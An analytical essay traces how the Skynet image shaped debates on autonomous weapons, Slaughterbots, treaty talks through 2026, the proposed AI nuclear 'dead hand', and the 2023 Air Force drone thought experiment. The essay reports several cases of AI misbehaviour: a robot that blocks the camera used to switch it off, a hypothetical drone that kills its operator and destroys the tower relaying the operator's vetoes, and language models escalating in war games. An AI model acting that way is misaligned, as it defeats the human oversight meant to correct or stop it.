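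Seventeen months earlier, in May 2017, Work had promised a stricter limit, telling a conference that the Pentagon would not build weapons that "decide what target to hit," as quoted in Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017). A missile might get a list of five targets in order of priority, and if it could not find the fifth, it would dive into the sea or destroy itself. The 2018 missile also works within preset limits, but a person only describes the kind of target instead of listing the targets. Work still ruled out a weapon that chooses its own purpose. That rule would allow the Terminator of the 1984 film, since it never departs from the mission Skynet gave it.

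"Narrow" was an accurate description of the software then in use. Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large effort with modern AI, analyzed drone video, and a CNAS (2017) commentary reasonably called it "nothing like" Skynet. The description is no longer accurate. WBUR (2026) reported that in early 2026 the US military used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to help with air strikes on Iran, a day after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Work's 2018 assurance covered not only weapons but also software that draws up courses of action, which a general-purpose model can do among many other things.

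This does not mean that the Pentagon now has a Skynet, because broad ability and self-chosen goals are separate properties, though Work treated them as one. A model can handle most office tasks and still do only what its users ask, and a narrow system can behave in ways nobody wanted. At the 2017 conference where Work spoke, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg described a prototype warehouse robot whose only job was to put boxes down a chute. A camera watched the robot so that it could be switched off at the right moment, and the robot learned to block the camera. Jacob Vogelstein, a venture capitalist at the same event, thought an automated launch system with a coding error was much more likely to kill everyone than a scheming machine.

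Keeping systems narrow never gave as much protection as Work implied, but it did make them easier to test. In 2017 he relied on tests to show that machines would do what their makers expected "reliably and repeatedly," though he acknowledged that nobody had yet seen how large numbers of narrow systems would interact on one network. With a general-purpose model, testers cannot list all the tasks it might take on. Selva's flight examiner would get further now than in 2016, because a language model can answer questions about what it knows, but the examiner would still have to check whether the answers were true.

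Only the part of the assurance that says people make the decisions could still hold, and it depends on rules and on whether the Pentagon follows them. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including some weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The rules may also focus on the wrong thing. *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Directive 3000.09 would then have to cover the command network as well as the drone.

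## The film Slaughterbots and the complaint about Skynet, 2017–2022

Pentagon officials who promised not to build Skynet were addressing a fear that many of their critics did not have. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, encountered this misunderstanding at a meeting with "a very senior Defense Department official." Russell told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the official said he had consulted his experts and assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet. Russell had come to discuss a different risk. He reasoned that if this official had no idea what the scientists were talking about, probably nobody else did either, and that a short film might make it clear.

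Russell did not name the official or give a date, and only his account of the conversation is public, but the assurance resembles what Robert Work was telling audiences at the time.

### The complaint

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Russell, 2022), an account of his years of lobbying for a treaty, Russell complains that journalists keep illustrating the subject with rampaging Terminators. He writes that the pictures lead the public to take autonomous weapons for science fiction, when some already exist, and to think that the problem is Skynet "becoming conscious, hating humans, and trying to kill us all."

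He worries about the kind of autonomy a chess program has. Its programmers write the rules but do not choose the moves, and the program soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise chooses targets after launch from its camera images, and doing so requires no consciousness or malice. Whether a very capable AI could turn on its makers is a separate question.

Russell had better evidence of confusion among officials than among the public, since reminding Americans of *The Terminator* in Carpenter's survey had not made them any less opposed to the weapons.

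### Why numbers matter

Russell also disagreed with his own side about which danger to stress. Human Rights Watch had recruited him in February 2013 with a letter about robots that might shoot children holding toy guns. He came to see this focus on accidents as a strategic mistake. It drew attention away from how the weapons would change war, and the American and British delegations could reply that better software would hit fewer civilians. He doubted that moral arguments would move the major powers either. When he spoke to the CCW meeting in Geneva in 2015, he appealed to their self-interest with an argument in four steps:

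1. Without a human on board or at the controls, a weapon can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or an armed soldier. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range.
2. Factories could eventually turn out such weapons very cheaply, and one shipping container could hold a million.
3. No weapon needs its own operator, so a few people could send them all at once.
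4. Software can select the victims, for example all males aged 12 to 60 in a city or all members of a religious group.

He concluded that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction.

The third step separates these weapons from ordinary drones. Ten thousand piloted drones need thousands of pilots, but an autonomous fleet can grow with only more hardware. Russell compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task for each. He told Crowder that once the decision to kill is handed to a machine, "you can have as much death as you want."

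A million such drones would carry about three metric tons of explosive in total, less than a single fighter-bomber can drop. They could kill so many people because each charge would explode next to someone's head. Russell thinks an army would be satisfied with drones that succeed only 80 percent of the time. The army could send three at each target, and if their failures were independent, all three would fail less than 1 percent of the time.

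The worst case is a swarm that follows its instructions perfectly. Russell adds that a swarm would leave no radioactive crater and would spare valuable property. A conflict could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable.

The second step is the weakest, since it depends on somebody deciding to build millions of these weapons, and Russell calls the scenario speculative. His appeal to self-interest had a precedent. Scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass killing. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969. Russell did not persuade the American and British diplomats in Geneva, though he recalls being extremely popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan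 and Venezuela.

### Making and showing the film

In July 2015 Russell and his allies published an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers signed. When that also failed to produce a treaty, he wrote a one-page outline for a film. Space Digital, a British film and effects company, developed the script and kept little of his outline. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, paid for the production. The team avoided the word "drone" to keep remotely piloted aircraft, which the US military calls drones, out of the treaty talks. They chose "slaughterbots" from a list of 10 or 15 names.

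*Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes. It opens with a staged product launch, where the chief executive of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, presents a drone that fits in his palm. The drone recognizes faces, dodges attempts to catch it and fires a small explosive charge into a mannequin's skull. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of these drones could kill half a city. News reports then describe attacks by unknown people on members of Congress and on university students in several countries. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says that the film shows the result of combining and miniaturizing technologies that already exist. All the drones in the film are computer-generated.

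Russell showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, at the first meeting of a CCW group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The film had more than 2 million views within six weeks and more than 70 million across several platforms by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study published by the US government. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. He also reports that stills from the film "gradually began to replace Terminators" in press illustrations. This is his impression, not based on a count, and campaigners were still telling audiences in 2019 that they did not mean the Terminator.

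After the presentation, the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. By Russell's account, supporters of the ban, including Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, had also put the weapons 20 to 30 years away, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops." Russell told Crowder that a wartime crash program could produce the film's drone in under two years, with no research breakthroughs. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone center tested part of the design by firing a three-gram shaped charge at a model of a human head, and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of survival.

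### The argument with Paul Scharre

Paul Scharre, a CNAS analyst who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, criticized the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on December 22, 2017. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban, and that it was "very much science fiction."

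Scharre accepted that engineers could build the drone. His objection was to the rest of the plot, which he thought needed four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018):

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defenses against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

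He rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful." He pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. He also thought a treaty ban would not stop terrorists, who could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He wasn't sure that a ban would cover the film's drones, because they kill only the people they are sent to kill.

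Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. They cited two examples as evidence of what governments would do. The first was the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to attack people, which was already in mass production and came with a launcher for several at once. The second was a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a swarm. These examples show that the Pentagon wanted small drones in large numbers, but the drones fell well short of those in the film. The Switchblade had a 60-centimeter wingspan and needed a radio link to its operator, and the Perdix drones carried no weapons.

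On defenses, the four authors recalled the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to find countermeasures, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties they were "no more than 1.5 percent effective." This is a fair warning against assuming that a defense will arrive in time. It is less relevant to chicken wire, which, like an air raid shelter, protects the people behind it without bringing down any attackers. Wire would also defeat the tactic of sending three drones instead of one, because a barrier that stops the first will probably stop the others. In the film, larger drones get past barriers by blasting holes in walls. Scharre's answer was to add more layers, though neither wire nor extra layers would protect a crowd in the street.

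The sharpest disagreement was over terrorists. Russell and his co-authors expected lethal micro-drones to cost less than AK-47 rifles and estimated that the Islamic State group's 2015 budget, about $2 billion, could buy millions on the black market. Buying that many would have taken nearly the whole budget, but a small fraction of it would still have bought a large number. They argued that autonomy would shift power toward such groups because they could launch tens of thousands of drones but could never raise an army of that size.

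Russell had already given Crowder a better answer to the point about homemade weapons. Someone with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by remote control, so autonomy matters only with tens of thousands of drones, and making that many requires a factory. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons online, he said, but the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large quantities off the market, partly by making companies check who their customers are. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same without stopping every hobbyist. If Russell is right, Scharre's remark about terrorists is true but is a weak argument against a ban. Scharre's doubt that governments would mass-produce the weapons is harder to answer.

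Scharre's response in February, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), was conciliatory. He wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. He cited two recent attacks within a few weeks of each other, one by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and the other by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He predicted larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but thought it unlikely that the groups behind them could cause mass destruction.

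### Whether one frightening film can correct another

*Slaughterbots* dealt well with half of Russell's complaint. Its drones have no will of their own, so viewers are unlikely to conclude that the danger is a machine that wakes up and hates people. The film did less to show that autonomous weapons are real. Both the Russian ambassador and Scharre called it science fiction, the label Russell wanted to get rid of. Keith Scott of De Montfort University made a similar criticism in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* (2022), after the BBC invited Russell to give its Reith Lectures. He called the film "deliberately extreme" and thought it owed more to the television series *Black Mirror* than to reasoned analysis.

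The film may also have created its own misconception by tying the issue to one palm-sized drone. A viewer watching for slaughterbots could overlook the Turkish Kargu, a drone the size of a dinner plate that its maker revealed earlier in 2017, or the much larger Israeli Harpy. In the film, an executive selling the drones claims that nothing can stop them, and nobody contradicts him. When Crowder asked Russell whether he agreed, Russell answered, "Well, of course, he would say that," but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures.

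Not everyone who accepted the warning wanted a treaty. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, wrote on the site Lawfare two weeks after the film's release that such drones would be easy to mass-produce and that defenses were limited. He thought a drone's computer could fit in a package the size of a sugar cube. But he considered autonomous weapons "inevitable" and wanted governments to plan for attacks on civilians. *The Economist* also thought the drones might become feasible and doubted that arms control could stop them.

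The eight-minute film gave the public a better picture of the weapon and probably reached more people than any briefing could have. But its news coverage was invented, so it was not evidence for or against the claim Scharre disputed, that governments would build such weapons by the million.

### The weapons by 2026

Later events have undercut the ambassador's estimate. Ukraine attacks Russian soldiers with small swarms of drones that coordinate automatically under a single pilot, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a DeepLearning.AI article. People decide in advance whether to use lethal force. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer said. One person directing several weapons is a modest version of Russell's third step.

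It is harder to establish that a drone has chosen and killed a person entirely by itself. Russell cites a 2021 UN report on Libya, which says Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. He takes this as proof of an autonomous attack, but the quoted words leave open whether a person picked the targets. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross stated in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) that autonomous weapons "are already a reality" and spreading fast. Yet Swissinfo reported that at a press conference in Geneva that month, neither the Red Cross nor the UN could confirm that anyone had ever used one. Both positions can be right if armies have the weapons but outsiders cannot verify how they use them, since video of a strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

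Nobody has carried out an attack like those in the film. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports activists' claim that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in conflict zones in a few instances but are not yet widely used. So far events have followed Scharre's 2018 forecast more closely than the film's plot. That could change, because Scharre already thought the technology feasible and was forecasting what people would choose to do with it. Choussat (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that drones designed for mass killing need less precision than battlefield drones and face few remaining barriers, though he still describes the arrival of miniature autonomous weapons as "looming."

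### The treaty talks

The talks have moved more slowly than the development of the weapons. When Russell wrote in 2022, 30 countries had declared support for a ban, and the United States had proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead. CCW members later gave their expert group three years to work out the elements of an agreement, with a report due at the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In March 2026, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said progress was urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026).

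At the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement.

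In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that favors a treaty, describes the last night of bargaining. Around two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate," and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterward whether it is binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward." The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

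Russia now argued that the existing laws of war already govern the weapons, and no longer relied on the claim that they were decades away. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Both governments therefore had other reasons to resist a treaty, even if *Slaughterbots* and the war in Ukraine had answered the charge that the weapons were science fiction. Russell had come to expect this, and wrote in 2022 that arguments on the merits "play at best a secondary role" in arms control.

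He had also looked for a compromise. In late 2019 supporters and opponents of a ban met at Tegmark's house in Boston and discussed prohibiting only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. Their model was the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. A size limit follows from Russell's argument about numbers. It would ban swarms of small drones that hunt people but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing, though it would concede that machines may be allowed to decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

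In December 2017 he put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even. The new mandate runs past December 2027, so a ban by then would almost certainly have to come from outside the CCW. Russell has suggested the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, or a separate treaty like the one on landmines. Løvold also wants states to go outside the CCW. Such a treaty could pass without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind them unless they joined, and both have the factories to build millions of small drones.

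## The 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand"

The treaty talks in Geneva dealt with drones and robots, not nuclear launch authority. On August 16, 2019, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence made a proposal much closer to Skynet. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) wrote that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." A dead hand is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation after a country's leaders have died or lost contact with their forces. Adam Lowther directed research at an institute at Louisiana Tech, and Curtis McGiffin is a retired colonel. Their article appeared on War on the Rocks, a website that many defense officials read.

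### The argument from time

Lowther and McGiffin divided nuclear command into three tasks: detecting an attack, deciding on a response and directing the forces to carry it out. All three must happen while the enemy's weapon is in flight. In the 1950s Soviet bombers took hours to reach the United States. A land-based ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might take six minutes, according to Rich Moore, a RAND Corporation engineer they quoted. Other new Russian weapons are harder to detect. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, and an enemy could use them first to knock out the command system.

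The argument then runs as follows:

1. Faster and stealthier weapons shorten the time between warning and impact.
2. A president may be unable to decide, or to get an order out, before the weapons land.
3. An enemy who believes this may think a surprise attack could succeed, which weakens deterrence.
4. A machine that acts on decisions the president has already made could respond in time, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to attack.

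A false alarm from 1979 gives some numbers to test this with. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call from his military aide, who told him that 200 Soviet missiles had taken off 30 seconds earlier. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsch, 2025), a Politico article, quotes Brzezinski recalling that the rules gave him two minutes to verify the report, then four more to wake the president, go over the options, get a decision and start the response. The sequence would have ended six and a half minutes after launch. The table compares this with the flight times that Lowther and McGiffin gave.

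| Weapon | Flight time | Time left after the 1979 sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ballistic missile | About 30 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | About 15 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 6 minutes | None; it lands 30 seconds too soon |

If software replaced the four minutes of waking, briefing and deciding with an instant match to a prepared response, the order would go out two and a half minutes after launch, three and a half minutes before even the cruise missile arrived. But in 1979 the aide called back with one minute left and reported a false alarm. An automatic system that had accepted the first warning would have ordered retaliation about three minutes before that call.

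The example also assumes somebody notices the launch within 30 seconds. A stealthy cruise missile might go unnoticed for much of its flight, and deciding faster cannot recover that time. Lowther and McGiffin hoped AI would also speed up detection, but software can only interpret what the sensors pick up.

Confirming an attack can take longer than deciding how to respond. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a 1992 interview in which General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the Soviet timetable. Satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but Soviet officers did not consider the attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Confirmation therefore took more than half the flight time. The leaders could then take more than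 ten minutes to decide, because the order needed only 13 seconds to reach every launch site.

Lowther and McGiffin were imprecise about the time available for the decision. They wrote, without citing a source, that a president might have "at most, six minutes," which is also the flight time they gave for the hypersonic cruise missile. Five years later they put the decision time at less than ten minutes. They also conceded that hypersonic cruise missiles were still in development, so the six-minute attack was a forecast in 2019.

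They presented AI as the last of four options. The United States could instead make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, a policy they called "antithetical to American values." Or it could place missiles close to its rivals to press them to negotiate. The article ends more cautiously than its title suggests, since the two men wrote that the choice among these options was not their "primary concern."

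### A comparison they expected

Lowther and McGiffin admitted early on that readers would think of *Dr. Strangelove* and its doomsday machine, *WarGames* and its launch computer, and *The Terminator*. They replied only that the "prophetic imagery of these science fiction films is quickly becoming reality." This doesn't answer the objection, and a nervous reader could take it as an admission that the fear is justified. Further on, they called AI "no panacea" and wrote that nobody should dismiss experts' fears that designers could lose control of their creations.

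They distinguished narrow AI from general AI by how hard each would be to build, not how safe it would be. AlphaGo Zero had mastered the board game Go by playing it repeatedly. There are no practice games for nuclear war, so they expected a general system that learns to be much harder to build than a narrow one.

The plan would remove human decisions from strategic defense, as happens in the history that the Terminator recounts in the 1991 film. The president would approve a set of responses in advance, and the software would "detect an attack, decide which response is appropriate" and direct it. The plan does not require the machine to become self-aware or turn on its owners. This makes it closer to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which retaliates automatically and has no goals of its own.

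Skynet ought to be the obvious comparison for a proposal about nuclear command, but critics of this one also invoked two older films. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two men wanted to "give artificial intelligence control over the launch button." Motherboard called the proposal "a terrible idea." The longest rebuttal, by the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien, mentions Skynet in its title but not in its text.

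### What Perimeter does

The proposal's title comes from "Dead Hand," the Western nickname for the Soviet system Perimeter. Officials in Moscow have confirmed little about it. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) cites the Russian defense ministry's website, which dates the system's introduction to 1986, and a 2011 interview in which the commander of the missile forces said it was still on duty. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, told Hirsch in 2025, "I believe it is operational."

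Perimeter is a backup for the normal command network. If an attack destroys that network, special rockets take off and, in flight, broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles in silos and submarines.

The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* is about the last years of the US-Soviet arms race, described the human role in Perimeter on Daily Kos (2009). Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. Their checklist asked whether someone had switched the system on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, the officers had the power to launch the command rockets. Buchanan and Imbrie's *The New Fire*, extracted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, adds that Perimeter stays dormant as long as its link to the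 General Staff works. Soviet planners also drew up a version without the officers, but Hoffman says they decided against it because it seemed too risky even to them.

The witnesses disagree about whether the automatic trigger was ever built. Korobushin told his interviewer that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button." When asked about accidents such as earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and was for use only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed the trigger and that two of his superiors had approved it. But according to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized."

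*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports the same disagreement among the other people interviewed. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable, while several others said the trigger went into service for use in crises. Surikov seems the better witness, since he was reporting the failure of his own design. But the evidence is largely people's memories, some recorded only in an interviewer's notes. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim, which he calls unconfirmed, that AI software now runs the system.

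Even the fully automatic version of Perimeter would have differed from Skynet, which starts a war. Somebody had to switch Perimeter on, and it would have acted only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter could wait when a warning came in, because retaliation would follow even if they died. Lowther and McGiffin instead wanted a system that would choose a response from "its own assessment of the inbound threat," before anything had exploded. They described the design as "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch." It was also more dangerous in one respect, because a false radar or satellite warning, which could not trigger Perimeter by itself, could trigger their system if the software classified it as a real attack.

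### The replies of September 2019

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied on War on the Rocks within four weeks. He first disputed the threat, arguing that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle takes a less predictable path than an ordinary missile but is slower over a long distance, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could hardly reach STRATCOM's inland headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines able to fire cruise missiles at Washington had been a danger since the Cold War. He did not discuss the hypersonic cruise missile, the only weapon in the original article with a six-minute flight time.

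He then asked what data the machine would use. Both players in Go can see every stone on the board, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and, once fighting started, attack the sensors and the links between them. O'Brien thought people would struggle with this too, but he saw no sign that a computer would handle it better.

He did not object to using AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a port known for storing nuclear warheads, and again as it unloaded in Cuba. Nobody connected the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software might have done so while US commanders were still planning to invade the island.

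O'Brien suggested cheaper remedies for the shortage of time, such as more mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. A president could also give submarine captains a letter of last resort, with orders to follow if the government is gone. Like the dead hand, the letter records a decision in advance, but a crew carries out the orders and has days to find out whether the war is real.

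The second step of the argument has a gap because speed matters mainly for the missiles in silos, which an enemy can target. The United States keeps the option of firing them while an attack is on its way, a policy officially called "Launch Under Attack," according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. A president who misses that chance still has the submarines at sea. In 1979, William Odom, an officer on Carter's national security staff, objected to rapid launches in a memo that the National Security Archive (2019) published. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, and that those missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" anyway.

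Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which worked to get AI into use across the military, gave the Pentagon's answer. He had already brought up Skynet on March 12 that year, when Senator Gary Peters asked him and other officials about their main ethical concerns. Shanahan replied that the software Project Maven had fielded was "light years away from SKYNET and full autonomous weapon systems," according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-502*. Peters had not mentioned the film, and neither does Shanahan's prepared statement, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019).

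In September he spoke at Georgetown University. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* quotes him saying that nobody favored AI in the military more than he did, but that "there is one area where I pause," which was nuclear command. He had read the War on the Rocks article on whether America needs a dead hand, and said, "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'" His reasons were that a nuclear launch was "the ultimate human decision" and that the technology was immature. Only the second reason grows weaker as the technology improves.

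In the same talk he complained about hype, which he called mostly uninformed and sometimes "a Hollywood-driven killer robots/Terminator/SkyNet worst case scenario." He was speaking of AI in general, and the complaint was fair when applied to Maven's video software. But he had just rejected a real proposal to let software order a nuclear strike, from two people with long experience in the field.

### Manual and automatic

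Lowther and McGiffin did not properly answer the Skynet comparison until March 28, 2024, when they wrote in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* that their system "will never turn into" Skynet or the *WarGames* computer, because its separate tools would "not evolve into a sentient system." They said they opposed general AI, and they explained for the first time how the system would work.

Soon after an election, the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would run in one of two modes. In manual mode, it would process warnings faster and show the president the prepared response that best fits the attack, but the president would still decide. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so. The software would then detect an attack, match it to the closest prepared response and authorize the strike.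 Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each stage, and any disagreement would bring in a person.

Manual mode is decision support, and it has some merit. Presidents don't take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, and a leader who has thought through the options in peacetime may choose better under pressure. But this benefit comes from practicing, which doesn't require AI.

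Automatic mode is harder to defend. The two men wrote that their approach avoids "giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority," yet in this mode the software authorizes a nuclear strike. Even if the president made the decision beforehand, a real attack will rarely match a scenario exactly, and the software would judge which scenario is closest. A president might want to treat a single missile, perhaps fired by mistake, differently from the small deliberate attack it most resembles.

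The safeguards also work against the proposal's purpose. Algorithms that read the same faulty sensor will tend to agree with each other, so the present system checks satellite data against radar. That check takes time, and a weapon with a six-minute flight leaves very little. If the algorithms disagree, a person has to resolve the conflict within the same few minutes that the proposal described as too short for a president.

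By 2025 Lowther was describing a more modest system. He told Hirsch that the president would program responses in advance, "such that if the system lost contact with the president, then it automatically responds," and added that Perimeter does the same. This is safer than a system that acts on any warning, but it is nearly the dead man's switch that the 2019 proposal was meant to go beyond. Lowther doubted that it would be more dangerous than relying on human decisions. The false alarm of 1979 is evidence against his view, because the correction arrived in the time people took to reach a decision.

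His view remains a fringe one. Hirsch reported that the United States has no such system and that most defense experts still think it "insane" to give AI any say over nuclear arsenals. Christian Brose, head of strategy at Anduril, a company that sells AI systems to the military, wanted AI "nowhere near nuclear command and control."

Hirsch also described war games at Stanford in which Jacquelyn Schneider's team put five language models in charge of fictional crises. Almost all of the models escalated, some as far as nuclear strikes. Those models are now several generations old, and Lowther's system would pick from a president's list instead of devising a strategy. The games are therefore better evidence of the risk of asking a chatbot for advice in a crisis than of the risk of Lowther's system.

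### Shanahan's later view

Shanahan returned to the subject in September 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published by the Arms Control Association. He still insisted that people must decide on a launch, but he now considered that the easy part, because he thought most governments could agree to forbid automated launches. He was worried about AI's advice, and thought the agreement on launches drew attention away from all the other places where AI might shape a president's view of events.

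He thought AI could improve early warning, help inspectors verify arms control agreements, and make warheads safer and more reliable. He counted launch decisions, and anything that greatly speeds them up, among the bad uses. He also warned about software that could track submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country that feared losing those forces would have more reason to strike first. Such tracking would also undercut O'Brien's case, since his answer to the shortage of time relied on submarines that an enemy cannot find.

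Shanahan expected the less visible problems to come from outside nuclear command. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarize reports on an enemy's troop movements. The summary would go into a wider assessment that planners use to prepare nuclear options. An error in the summary could reach the president without anyone in the room knowing that a model had written the summary. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves across many systems, would make such errors harder to trace. Like Klare, he worried about automation bias.

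Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its command systems. This is hard to reconcile with STRATCOM's plan to speed up decisions with AI, which he quoted in the same article. He also judged the language models of 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence work that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved much since then, but the problem remains because officials will rely more on a model that is usually right. His forecast about neighboring systems proved correct within six months, when the US military used Claude to help with air strikes on Iran.

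His article does not mention Skynet. His most specific demand is that anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options be required to say so, because in a crisis "there may be no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence."

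## The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that killed its own operator for interfering with its mission. It was the kind of worst-case Hollywood scenario that Shanahan had complained about in 2019. The scenario was only a thought experiment, but news sites in several countries reported it as a real simulation, and some mentioned Skynet or the Terminator.

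### From the conference to the correction

The Royal Aeronautical Society held its summit on future air and space combat on May 23 and 24, 2023, with nearly 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Business Insider dates Hamilton's talk to the second day. Hamilton was a test pilot who had helped develop a system that takes control of an F-16 from its pilot when the plane is about to hit the ground. Pilots had resisted the system, but Lockheed Martin says it has saved ten of them, according to *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing.

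*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a very long article by the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, covers topics ranging from artillery ammunition to the late payment of small suppliers. Hamilton's remarks come near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" He does not mention Skynet in any of the remarks the editors quote.

By their account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The operator sometimes forbade a strike on a site, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat," so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton concluded that nobody should discuss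 AI without discussing ethics.

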